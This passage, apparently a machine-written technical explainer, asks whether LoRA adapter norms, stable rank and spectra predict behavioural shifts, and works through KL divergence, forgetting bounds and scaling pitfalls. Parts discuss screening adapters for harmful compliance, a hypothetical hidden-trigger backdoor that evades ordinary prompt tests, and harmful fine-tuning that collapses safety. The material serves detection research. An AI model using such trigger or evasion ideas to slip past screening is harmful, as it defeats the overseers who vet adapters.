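# Whether adapter norm, stable rank or spectrum predicts the size of a behavioural shift

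## Adapters, summaries of their weights, and measures of behaviour change

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a large language model without altering the model's own weights. Training produces a small separate file, the adapter, which changes the model's behaviour whenever it is loaded. Adapters are shared separately from the model, and a person who downloads one, or a company that hosts its customers' adapters, will want to know how much it changes the model's behaviour. The obvious check is to run the model with and without the adapter on many prompts and compare the answers. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, describes such testing as expensive, slow and gameable, since suitable prompts may not exist or an adversary may have written them.

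A few lines of code can calculate, from the adapter file, the overall size of the change to each weight matrix and how evenly that change spreads over different directions. This takes less compute than testing behaviour because it doesn't require running the model. Whether these numbers track the size of the behavioural change is an empirical question, and the answer depends on which number and which behaviour are measured, so both need exact definitions first.

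### What an adapter contains

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers that each turn one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving a pretrained matrix W fixed and training a correction to add to it:

W + ΔW, where ΔW = (α/r)BA

If W has m rows and n columns, then B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The number r is the adapter's rank, and it is small (8, 16 and 64 are all common). The constant α, which the developer picks before training, sets the scaling factor α/r. An input x now produces Wx + (α/r)BAx, which is the old output plus a correction. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, W has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 between them. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so ΔW begins at zero and everything in it comes from training.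 (Some later variants start elsewhere, and then the starting value has to come off before anyone measures the change.)

Adapters are easy to store and share because they are so small. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and adapted only the query and value matrices in each attention layer. This shrank the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred customised versions need about 354 gigabytes in total, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

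An adapter file holds one pair of B and A for each adapted matrix. Paul's adapters, for instance, cover the query and value matrices in all 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so each adapter has 56 pairs and makes 56 separate updates. A single number for the whole adapter has to combine measurements of all its updates. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, take the square root of the sum of the squared norms, but for effective rank (defined below) they take a plain average. A matrix that hardly changed therefore adds almost nothing to the total norm but counts as much as any other in the average rank.

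Adapters can be sensibly compared only by statistics of the scaled product of B and A. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes the norms of both factors but leaves their product, and so the model's behaviour, the same. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) accordingly computes all its statistics on the scaled product and never on A or B separately.

### The singular value decomposition

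The singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece picks out one direction in the input, multiplies whatever part of the input lies along it by a fixed number, and sends the result out along one direction in the output:

ΔWx = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

The multipliers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0 are the singular values, and the ordered list of them is the spectrum. The directions v and u are the singular vectors. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions, so the pieces do not overlap. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 nonzero singular values per matrix, so 16 numbers give the strength of every direction in an update with 16.8 million entries.

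The spectrum omits an update's directions, so two updates with the same spectrum can respond to entirely different inputs. Every summary defined below uses only the spectrum and therefore can't distinguish between such updates.

### Size and spread

Suppose an update has four nonzero singular values: 4, 2, 2 and 1.

Two of the standard summaries measure the size of the update. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, here √(16 + 4 + 4 + 1) = 5. It equals the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so it is the ordinary length of the update when its entries are treated as a single vector. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, here 4, which is the largest factor by which the update can stretch an input.

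The remaining summaries estimate how many directions the update uses to a meaningful degree. Ordinary rank is a poor measure of this because it counts a direction with a strength of one millionth the same as the strongest. Stable rank divides the squared Frobenius norm by the squared spectral norm, which here is 25/16, or about 1.56. Ipsen and Saibaba (2024), in *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices*, show that it always lies between 1 and the ordinary rank. In one of their examples, each singular value is half the one before, and the stable rank never passes 4/3, however large the ordinary rank is.

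Stable rank can rise when an update loses a direction, because its denominator depends only on the top singular value. Removing the strongest direction from the example leaves a spectrum of 2, 2, 1. The update is now smaller and has one fewer direction, but its stable rank rises from 1.56 to 2.25. Ipsen and Saibaba prove that deleting a row or column of a matrix can also raise its stable rank, though it never raises ordinary rank.

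Effective rank uses the whole spectrum. In *The Effective Rank* (2007), Roy and Vetterli defined it as the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. In the example, this division gives shares of 4/9, 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. Their entropy, −Σ p log p, is about 1.273, so the effective rank is about 3.57. The effective rank is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank only when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

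The participation ratio is another soft count of the singular values. It is usually defined as the square of the sum of their squares, divided by the sum of their fourth powers, which here gives 625/289, or about 2.16.

A last group of measures describes spectral decay, or how fast the singular values fall. One measure counts the directions needed to reach a given share of the "energy", the sum of squared singular values. In the example, the energy shares are 64%, 16%, 16% and 4%, so three directions reach 95% and all four are needed for 99%. Another measure counts the singular values above a cutoff. The two counts can differ greatly for the same matrix. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) reports both for updates obtained by starting from trained LoRA solutions and optimising the full matrix directly. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another,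 one such update had 44 singular values above a ten-thousandth of the largest, while 8 directions held 99% of its energy.

None of the measures of spread depends on overall scale, so multiplying ΔW by ten changes only the two norms. These measures also show that the rank in an adapter's settings is only an upper limit on the number of directions the update uses. Kazakov and Javat (2026), in *Structure Over Scale*, found high-rank LoRA runs that concentrated their energy in relatively few directions, though they add that effective rank alone does not determine how well the resulting model performs. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, computed effective ranks for both kinds of update and concluded that the measure was not enough to explain the differences in behaviour between them.

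### One name, several formulas

Papers use these names loosely, so comparing figures across papers can be seriously misleading. The most common source of confusion is whether the shares are calculated from the singular values or their squares. Paul uses plain singular values, as in Roy and Vetterli's original definition. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Roy and Vetterli but uses squared singular values, as do Tang and Yang. Squaring gives the strong directions more weight, so the value in the example drops from 3.57 to 2.72.

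The participation ratio has the same problem. *BQ-LoRA* (2026) computes it from plain singular values, which gives 3.24 where squared singular values give 2.16. Its rank-16 binary adapters score 15.9 and 16.0 by that formula on two 7-billion-parameter models, while QLoRA (LoRA trained on top of a compressed base model) scores 8.1 and 8.4. The difference is real, but QLoRA's scores would be lower under the squared formula.

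"Effective rank" has still other meanings. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some authors use it as a name for stable rank. *Behemoth* (2026), which studies how to edit facts in models trained on synthetic data, uses it for the number of directions that capture 95% of the weight change.

| Summary | Formula | Value for (4, 2, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | √Σσ² | 5 |
| Spectral norm | σ₁ | 4 |
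| Stable rank | Σσ² / σ₁² | 1.56 |
| Participation ratio, squared values | (Σσ²)² / Σσ⁴ | 2.16 |
| Participation ratio, plain values | (Σσ)² / Σσ² | 3.24 |
| Effective rank, squared values | exp(entropy of σ²/Σσ²) | 2.72 |
| Effective rank, plain values | exp(entropy of σ/Σσ) | 3.57 |
| Directions holding 95% of energy | count | 3 |
| Ordinary rank | count of σ > 0 | 4 |

Some of the ordering in the table holds for every matrix. Stable rank never exceeds the participation ratio computed from squared singular values, which never exceeds the effective rank computed from the same squares, which never exceeds the effective rank computed from the unsquared values. So if one paper reports an effective rank of 3 from squared values and another reports 3 from unsquared values, the first has the flatter spectrum. Anyone with the adapter can compute either version, but the published figure alone is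 generally not enough to convert between them.

### Measures of behaviour change

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). KL divergence compares two such sets of probabilities, P and Q:

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(token) × log[P(token)/Q(token)]

KL divergence is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical, and it has no upper limit. Its value depends on which model comes first. Forward KL is KL(base || fine-tuned), and reverse KL is KL(fine-tuned || base). Suppose the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the fine-tuned model gives them 99% and 1%. Forward KL is then 1.61 and reverse KL is only 0.64 (using natural logarithms). Forward KL is larger because it weights the comparison by the base model's probabilities, and the base model gives 50% to a token that the fine-tuned model gives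 only 1%.

The meanings of "forward" and "reverse" KL also depend on which model a paper treats as the reference. Tang and Yang study distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher, so their forward KL is KL(teacher || student) and does not involve the base model. They also distinguish between measurements by which model generated the text, which matters just as much. Next-token probabilities depend on the preceding words, so a KL averaged over the base model's text can differ from one averaged over the fine-tuned model's. If fine-tuning has given the model a new style, its text will include contexts that rarely occur in the base model's.

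Loss is the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the token that actually comes next, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. On text sampled from the base model, the expected rise in loss after fine-tuning equals the forward KL. This equality fails on other text, where the loss may even fall, although KL is never negative.

Forgetting, the loss of abilities that the model had before fine-tuning, has no single agreed measure. Shuttleworth and colleagues use two. For LLaMA2-7B, they average the scores on three benchmarks (HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge). For RoBERTa, which does not generate text from left to right, they use a stand-in for the loss on a sample of its pretraining data. Benchmarks are less sensitive, because a multiple-choice score changes only when the model's chosen answer changes, and the probabilities of the answers can shift a good deal before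 that happens.

The usual measure of safety loss is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Paul uses HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, and classifies the responses with Llama-Guard-3-1B, a small safety classifier. The ASR can depend heavily on the judge. Some of Paul's adapters damaged the model so badly that it repeated tokens meaninglessly. The classifier labelled this output unsafe, giving an ASR of 0.994, while a second judge, GPT-4o, found no harmful answers.

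The measured shift also depends on the prompts. Paul trained some adapters to prefer harmful answers and others to prefer unhelpful ones. The first group reached a mean ASR of 0.266 and the second 0.153, against 0.112 for ordinary adapters. HEx-PHI contains nothing that would reveal a loss of helpfulness, so the second group's low score doesn't show that training for unhelpfulness barely changed the model.

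KL divergence, loss and benchmark scores also depend on the prompts used to measure them, while an adapter's Frobenius norm does not. For example, an adapter with a hidden trigger phrase might show almost no KL divergence on ordinary questions and a large divergence on questions containing the phrase, even though ΔW is the same in both cases. A claim that some norm "predicts behaviour change" is therefore incomplete without specifying the prompts.

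### Detecting, identifying and sizing a change

Three statistics recur in the experiments. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two quantities order the cases, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). R-squared is the share of the variation in an outcome that a fitted formula accounts for. AUC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

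Spearman correlation uses only the order of the values. Norms of 1, 2, 3 and 4 paired with KLs of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 9 give a correlation of 1, even though the 9 could not be predicted from the first three pairs. AUC needs a yes-or-no label and does not measure the size of a shift.

A weight measure might detect a change, identify what kind of change it is, or predict how large it is, and papers often conflate these uses. Almost any trained adapter has a nonzero norm, so detecting that something changed is trivial. People usually want detection to distinguish adapters with an unwanted change from ordinary ones. Identification means working out what the training was for, and a measure can fail at this while tracking the amount of training very well. In Paul's experiment, the Frobenius norm grew with the number of training steps in the same way whether the training favoured harmful answers or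 unhelpful ones, so it reflected the amount of training but not its aim.

A measure that only detects altered adapters can also appear to predict the size of the behavioural shift. For example, if ten altered adapters all behave worse than ten ordinary ones, a score of 1 for each altered adapter and 0 for each ordinary one has a Spearman correlation of about 0.87 with bad behaviour. Yet the score is the same for slightly altered and badly altered adapters. Similarly, across 24 adapters, Paul found a correlation of 0.72 between a classifier's score from the weights and ASR, and explains that it mainly reflects which side of the boundary an adapter falls on. Showing that a measure predicts size therefore requires comparing altered adapters with one another, since they all have the same yes-or-no label.

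## Why equal norms can give unequal changes in output

An adapter's norm measures how far the weights moved. The resulting change in the model's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, also depends on the inputs that reach the updated matrix and on everything the model computes afterwards. Updates with equal norms can therefore have very different effects on the output, and an example with one layer and two possible tokens is enough to show this.

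### From weights to probabilities

A language model's last weight matrix, W, takes a vector x that represents the text so far and gives every possible next token a score, or logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total, which turns them into probabilities. An update to this matrix changes the logits by

d = ΔWx

If p is the list of the base model's probabilities, the forward KL after the update is exactly

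KL(base || fine-tuned) = log(Σ pᵢ exp(dᵢ)) − Σ pᵢdᵢ

For small changes, a simpler expression comes close:

KL ≈ ½ d′(diag(p) − pp′)d

Here diag(p) is the diagonal matrix of the probabilities, and a prime turns a column into a row. The part after the ½ equals Σ pᵢdᵢ² − (Σ pᵢdᵢ)², the variance of the logit change when tokens occur with the base model's probabilities, so forward KL is about half this variance. Raising every logit by the same amount gives a variance of zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged, as Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) confirm in their derivation of the matrix diag(p) − pp′ in *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers*.

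Now suppose there are only two tokens, the base model gives each a probability of 0.5, and x = (1, 0). The table shows each matrix row by row.

| Update ΔW | Logit change | New probabilities | Frobenius norm | Stable rank | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] | (1, −1) | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.414 | 1 | 0.434 |
| [[1, 0], [1, 0]] | (1, 1) | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.414 | 1 | 0 |
| [[0, 1], [0, −1]] | (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50 | 1.414 | 1 | 0 |
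| [[0.5, 0], [−0.5, 0]] | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.73, 0.27 | 0.707 | 1 | 0.120 |

The three updates with norm 1.414 have the same spectrum, a single nonzero singular value of 1.414, yet only [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] changes the model's predictions. The update [[1, 0], [1, 0]] raises both logits by one, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The update [[0, 1], [0, −1]] uses only the second coordinate of the input, which is zero here. On the input (0, 1), it would produce a KL of 0.434, while [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] would have no effect.

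The same update also tends to change the base model's uncertain predictions more than its confident ones. If the base model had given the two tokens probabilities of 99% and 1%, a logit change of (1, −1) would have produced a KL of only 0.011. The opposite change, which favours the unlikely token, would have produced 0.042.

### Why stable rank cannot give the size of a shift

Halving [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] cuts the KL from 0.434 to 0.120 but leaves the stable rank at 1. Like the other measures of spread, stable rank does not depend on overall scale, because rescaling ΔW multiplies the squared Frobenius norm and the squared spectral norm by the same factor. A developer could raise an adapter's scaling factor from near zero until the model produced nonsense without changing the stable rank.

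No measure of spread is enough by itself to predict the size of a shift. If one correlates with behaviour change across a set of adapters, the updates with flatter (or steeper) spectra in that set must also tend to be larger or to point in more sensitive directions. That pattern may well differ between sets of adapters.

Even when the Frobenius norm is known, stable rank adds information about how an update's effect varies across inputs. The spectral norm equals the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the stable rank, so an update with a Frobenius norm of 4 can multiply an input's length by up to 4 if its stable rank is 1, but by no more than 1 if its stable rank is 16. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the mean squared length of ΔWx is the same for both updates because it depends only on the Frobenius norm. At a fixed Frobenius norm, an update with a lower stable rank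 therefore has a stronger effect on fewer inputs.

### The same calculation for all the weights

Real adapters change dozens of matrices, most of them far from the last layer. The approximation still has the same form. If δ lists the changes to every weight in the model, then

KL ≈ ½ δ′Fδ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. To build it, one takes the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to all the weights, multiplies that gradient by its own transpose, and averages over inputs and over tokens drawn from the base model. *Brain-like Variational Inference* (2024) gives the short derivation, in which the error shrinks with the cube of the step. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) uses the same formula to explain natural gradient descent, a training method that limits how far predictions move at each step.

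The approximate KL is more sensitive to weight changes in some directions than in others, and F describes this sensitivity. The approximate KL can't exceed half of F's largest eigenvalue times the squared norm of δ. F's smallest eigenvalue is zero whenever some change to the weights has no effect on the output, as with [[1, 0], [1, 0]] above, so even a large norm doesn't guarantee that the approximate KL is above zero.

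Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When the Merge Coefficient Stops Mattering*, use this to split the quantity into two factors. They study image classifiers that absorb one LoRA adapter after another, and they estimate the damage to earlier tasks as δ′Fδ, with F computed on those tasks. This is the squared norm of the update multiplied by a sensitivity per unit of squared norm. Doubling the update quadruples the first factor and leaves the second alone. An adapter's norm supplies only the first factor, and the second requires running the model on data, which is what weight-only measures are meant to avoid. (F is also enormous. For a single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 it has about 280 trillion entries, so Liu, Sun and colleagues keep only its diagonal.)

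Updates with equal norms can change a layer's output by different amounts partly because the inputs are stronger in some directions than in others. The mean squared change in output is tr(ΔW H ΔW′), where H is the average of xx′ over the inputs x and tr adds up the diagonal entries. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) points out that this matches the Frobenius norm only when H is isotropic, that is, when the inputs are equally strong in every direction. If the inputs are typically ten times as large along one coordinate as along another, an update that acts only on the larger coordinate changes the output ten times as much as an equally large update that acts only on the smaller one.

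Mudarisov and colleagues tested this in language models by perturbing hidden states, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, and measuring the KL at the output. At each layer, they used their version of F to identify the sensitive directions, then compared perturbations in those directions with perturbations of equal length in the remaining directions. The sensitive directions produced KLs that were orders of magnitude larger at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the output. The number of sensitive directions, measured by a participation ratio, stayed far below the dimension of the hidden state.

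*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) found a similar contrast while trying to repair wrong answers. For 72 altered test items on which a model failed, the experimenters moved its hidden state halfway towards its state on the unaltered item. This improved the correct answer's margin by 2.153 on average and fixed 51.4% of the failures. Random moves of the same length improved it by 0.013 and fixed 2.8%. This compares a direction chosen for its effect with random ones, so the gap is close to the largest one could expect, although training also selects directions for their effect.

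### An upper bound on forgetting

If forgetting means a rise in loss on old data, it can include a linear term that KL lacks. KL is zero before the update and can't go lower, so a tiny step in any direction changes it only to second order. In the two-token example, [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.127 if the first token is the right one and raises it to 2.127 if the second is, but the KL is 0.434 in both cases. In real models, Mudarisov and colleagues found that the quadratic formula predicted KL well at moderate perturbation sizes, whereas the linear term dominated the change in loss on the actual next tokens.

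Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, include both terms in a bound on forgetting. Their method, CoDyRA, trains a model on a series of tasks while penalising the rank of each update, and the bound is their argument for doing so:

forgetting ≤ ‖g‖ ‖ΔW‖ + (L/2) ‖ΔW‖²

Here ‖·‖ denotes the Frobenius norm. The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the old data before the update, and L limits how quickly that gradient can change as the weights change. Rank matters because ‖ΔW‖ is at most √r times the product of the spectral norms of B and A, where r is the number of directions in use.

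If its smoothness assumption holds, the bound sets an upper limit on the forgetting that an update of a given norm can cause. A small enough update cannot cause much forgetting, but an update of any size may cause none, so the bound doesn't predict how much forgetting will occur. The gap between the bound and the actual forgetting depends on how loose the inequalities in the proof are.

The bound's biggest simplification is that it ignores the direction of the update. The proof begins with the inner product of g and ΔW, which is positive if the update moves uphill on the old loss, negative if downhill, and zero if sideways. Replacing this with ‖g‖ ‖ΔW‖ treats every update as if it moved straight uphill. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their bound controls magnitude and not alignment. The constant L is also a worst case, because it has to cover the sharpest curvature anywhere nearby. The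 step from norm to rank is loose too. With the spectral norms of A and B nearly constant, going from rank 1 to rank 16 would allow ‖ΔW‖ to grow fourfold, but in their experiments it grew only about 1.8 times, from 4.21 to 7.44.

Their own measurements show how much room is left under the ceiling. They retrained CLIP, a model that matches images with text, at five different ranks, with a penalty that held the total norm near 3.8:

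| Rank | Frobenius norm | Gain on the new task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 22.37 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 3.73 | 22.93 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 24.93 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 3.79 | 24.87 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 3.97 | 22.87 | 0.10 |

With three runs per rank, the differences among ranks 4, 8 and 16 are mostly noise, but rank-1 updates clearly caused more forgetting. The small differences in norm can't explain this, because the rank-16 updates had the largest norm and caused little forgetting. Lu and colleagues suggest that a rank-1 update concentrates on directions that many tasks share. The result conflicts with a simple reading of the bound, in which lower rank means less forgetting.

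Without the norm penalty, the effect of rank depended on where the adapters were placed. On a texture-recognition task, raising the rank from 4 to 16 increased forgetting from 14.8 to 18.4 when the adapters were in CLIP's image encoder and reduced it from 3.5 to 2.0 when they were in its text encoder. In a ten-task sequence with CoDyRA, the distance from the original weights rose from 3.1 to 7.5, while accuracy on three unseen datasets rose from 56.2% before training to 58.0% at the end. The bound is consistent with all of these results, but it would also be consistent with the opposite results. The same caution applies to rank-dependent bounds on KL for GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that scores groups of sampled answers.

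Any bound based on the worst case is weak for large language models, because the worst case is very bad. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved all the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in different directions, matching the norms. In random directions, benchmark scores barely changed up to some distance and then collapsed. In the worst direction an optimiser could find, scores had already collapsed at the smallest step tested.

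Fine-tuning directions fell in between. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved like a random one, and the direction from a round of training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, did damage sooner. Ten steps of training on harmful examples gave a direction along which safety collapsed quickly while scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up, so an update of a given norm could change safety much more than the other behaviours.

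### Depth, normalisation and nonlinearity

A change in an early layer has to pass through every later one. For a network with ReLU activations, *On the Expressive Power of Weight Quantization in Large Language Models* (2026) bounds the change's effect on the output by the product of the update's spectral norm, the length of the layer's input and the spectral norms of all the later weight matrices. Two updates with the same spectral norm can therefore have different upper bounds if they are at different depths, whatever their directions.

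Changes in several layers also compound. *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning* (2020) shows that a product over the relative changes to each layer controls the relative change in the network's output. For networks with no nonlinearities, *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives a limit proportional to

(1 + relative change in layer 1) × (1 + relative change in layer 2) × … − 1

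With 28 layers and a 1% change in each, the compounded change can reach 0.32. With a 10% change in each, it can reach 13.4, so ten times the norm allows about 42 times the effect. Transformers have shortcuts around each layer and normalisation between layers, so these figures illustrate the compounding and are not estimates for a real model.

Changes in different layers can also cancel one another. If a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn, both equal to 1, raising both by 10% turns an output of 1 into 1.21, while raising one and lowering the other by 10% gives 0.99. The total norm of the change is the same in both cases because a sum of squares doesn't depend on the signs of the changes. The entries of F that link weights in different layers capture this interaction, but a diagonal approximation omits them.

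Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard length, so if an update only makes a hidden state longer, the next normalisation removes the difference. A change perpendicular to the hidden state survives, but the normalisation divides it by the hidden state's length, so the same update has less effect where hidden states are long. This may help to explain a result in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), which compared equally large changes to the direction and the length of hidden states in layers 8 to 15. At the smallest size tested, changing direction raised the loss 42.9 times as much as changing length. At large sizes the average ratio was only 1.69, since both kinds of change had nearly ruined the model. The ranking also depended on the behaviour tested, as changing length did more damage than changing direction on a test of grammatical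 judgement.

Nonlinearities add thresholds. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so a unit with input −1 still outputs zero after an increase of 0.9 but outputs 0.1 after an increase of 1.1. The formula with F describes small steps around the base model, so it doesn't account for units that switch on only after larger steps. The softmax has the opposite effect for large enough changes, making the KL grow more slowly than the quadratic formula implies. Doubling [[1, 0], [−1, 0]] raises the KL from 0.434 to 1.325, a factor of about three instead of four.

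### When norm should predict well

The obstacles mostly disappear if the update's direction stays fixed and only its scale varies. Multiplying the update by c then multiplies the approximate KL by c². In the two-token example, norms of 1.414, 0.707 and 0.354 give KLs of 0.434, 0.120 and 0.031, and the ratio between successive KLs approaches four as the norm shrinks. *LARA* (2026) reports that perplexity on the training distribution moved steadily from the base model's value to the trained model's as the strength of small adapters acting on hidden states increased from 0 to 1.

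Benchmark scores are less sensitive than probabilities and may not change as steadily. Chen and colleagues found their flat basins in benchmarks that mark each generated answer right or wrong, and smooth curves in benchmarks based on likelihood. Even along one direction, the norm might therefore track KL closely without predicting the point at which a model starts failing a test.

Norm can also predict well when the directions differ but are effectively random. The best evidence comes from quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory. Malinovskii, Panferov and colleagues (2024), in *Pushing the Limits of Large Language Model Quantization via the Linearity Theorem*, show that for small rounding errors

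rise in perplexity ≈ Σ aₗ ‖ΔWₗ‖² / ‖Wₗ‖²

where the sum runs over layers and aₗ is a constant for each layer that doesn't depend on the rounding method. On Llama 3.1 8B the formula predicted perplexity well from 8 bits down to about 3, below which the errors were too large. This is a real success for the Frobenius norm, though it needs a separate constant for each layer, because equal relative errors in different layers do unequal damage.

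The theorem's assumptions are hard to carry over to adapters. It assumes that the original weights are at a minimum of perplexity or that the rounding errors average to zero, either of which removes the first-order term. It also assumes that, within a layer, errors of the same size raise perplexity by about the same amount whatever their direction. Rounding errors can plausibly meet these conditions because they aren't chosen for their effect on the output, whereas training chooses an adapter's update for that effect.

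The spectrum of fine-tuning updates also differs from that of noise. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) compared a supervised fine-tuning update with the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower, and its top direction held 6.6 times as much of the energy, although the two had similar counts of singular values above 1% of the largest (97% and 99.6% of full rank). Predictions of output change from the norm, if calibrated on random perturbations, could therefore be badly wrong for a trained adapter.

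Norm should predict the change in output best when a single adapter is rescaled, because the direction of the weight change stays fixed. It should be less reliable across successive checkpoints from one training run, since the direction can change during training. It should be least reliable across adapters trained on different data or with different objectives, which are the ones someone screening downloads would have to compare. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared training methods and found that the size of the weight change did not consistently track forgetting, whereas KL divergence on the new task did.

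## How initialisation, scaling and learning rate distort the measures

Two adapters can differ in norm because one changes the model more, because someone left out part of the calculation, or because the developers used different training settings. Calculation errors are easy to fix, but differences in training settings are harder to correct for because the learning rate, starting values and number of steps affect both the norm and how much the model learns and forgets.

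### Calculating the update correctly

Only the norm of the product BA is meaningful, because multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by the same constant doesn't change the model. A's norm mostly reflects its random start. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual implementation, in which each entry of A starts at a random value between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the length of the input. At rank 16 this gives A a Frobenius norm of about 2.3 before training, when ΔW is still zero. Calculating the norm of the product takes little compute, since ‖BA‖² is the trace of (B′B)(AA′), and B′B and AA′ are only r by r.

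B and A don't include the scaling factor, so it has to come from the adapter's settings. A variant called rsLoRA replaces the standard α/r with α/√r, because dividing by r shrinks the gradients too much at high ranks. With α = 128 and r = 64, the standard factor is 2 and the rsLoRA factor is 16. Two adapters with identical B and A can therefore differ eightfold in norm and, for small changes, about 64-fold in KL.

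Some methods initialise the adapter so that the product BA isn't zero. PiSSA computes the SVD of the pretrained matrix W and moves the components with the r largest singular values into B and A, while MiLoRA moves those with the r smallest. Both freeze the remainder, W − B₀A₀, where B₀ and A₀ are the starting values, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas for several such methods. With a scaling factor of 1, the change from the pretrained matrix is BA − B₀A₀, so measuring BA alone counts part of W as change.

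This error can be far larger than the update itself. Suppose W has singular values 10, 5, 2 and 1 and the adapter has rank 2. Before any training, BA has a norm of 11.18 under PiSSA and 2.24 under MiLoRA, though neither method has changed the model. If training then raises the largest singular value of PiSSA's BA from 10 to 10.1 and changes nothing else, the update has a norm of 0.1 and a stable rank of 1. Calculating from BA alone would give a norm of 11.27 and a stable rank of 1.25.

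Subtracting a PiSSA adapter's starting product from its trained product can double the rank, so a rank-16 adapter can make a rank-32 change. The subtraction also requires the starting values, which can't be recovered from the trained factors. It is wrong for the method described by He et al., which starts both factors at small random values and leaves the pretrained weights W unchanged, because the starting product is then part of the deployed change.

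DoRA needs a different calculation because it also trains a separate length for each column of the weight matrix. Raising every column's length by 1% changes W by 1% of its norm even if BA is zero, and the change has the same rank as W. This may partly explain why Kazakov and Javat measured much higher effective ranks for DoRA than for ordinary LoRA.

Scaling factors can differ even within one experiment. Lee and colleagues note that the MiLoRA experiments used a scaling factor of 2 for ordinary LoRA and 1 for MiLoRA and PiSSA. Comparing the raw products from those runs would underestimate the ordinary adapters' norms by half.

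### Different settings, same update

Once the calculation is right, the norm still depends on how the developer trained the adapter. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation*, prove that the scaling factor, the starting values and the learning rate are partly interchangeable. The exchange rate depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight by the learning rate times its gradient, while Adam first divides the gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. By their result, the following three runs produce the same ΔW at every step:

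| Setting | Original run | Equivalent under SGD | Equivalent under Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling factor | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Starting factors | A₀, B₀ | 4A₀, 4B₀ | 4A₀, 4B₀ |
| Learning rate | η | 16η | 4η |

The proof works by checking that the larger factors stay exactly four times as large. The gradient for A is the scaling factor times B′G, where G is the gradient for the full weight matrix. Cutting the scaling factor to a sixteenth and making B four times as large leaves A with a quarter of its original gradient. Since A has to move four times as far at each step, SGD needs 16 times the learning rate. Adam cancels the change in gradient size, so it needs only four times the learning rate.

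Zhang and colleagues compared training settings on a small five-layer network, using SGD for 2,500 steps and then Adam. Runs with equivalent settings had the same loss curves and weights. A run with a scaling factor of 1 and four times the learning rate, but without the larger starting values, did not match them.

The result also links two popular variants of LoRA. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A, and rsLoRA increases the scaling factor. If B starts at zero, multiplying its starting value has no effect, so under Adam a fourfold learning rate for B is equivalent to a fourfold scaling factor. Zhang and colleagues' language-model results don't fully fit this. At rank 16, their rsLoRA runs multiply the scaling factor by √16 = 4 and their LoRA+ runs multiply B's learning rate by 4, so the two should score the same. They nearly did on two coding tests, but on GSM8K, a test of school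 mathematics problems, rsLoRA scored 39.0% and LoRA+ 31.7%, with standard deviations of about half a point. Either the two set-ups differed in some other way, or the numerical errors ignored in the proof were large enough to matter.

### How fast an update grows

Zhang and colleagues also derive a law for the growth of the update. With a scaling factor of 1, after t steps of gradient descent,

‖ΔW‖² / mn ≈ r(nσ_A⁴ + mσ_B⁴) η²σ_G² t

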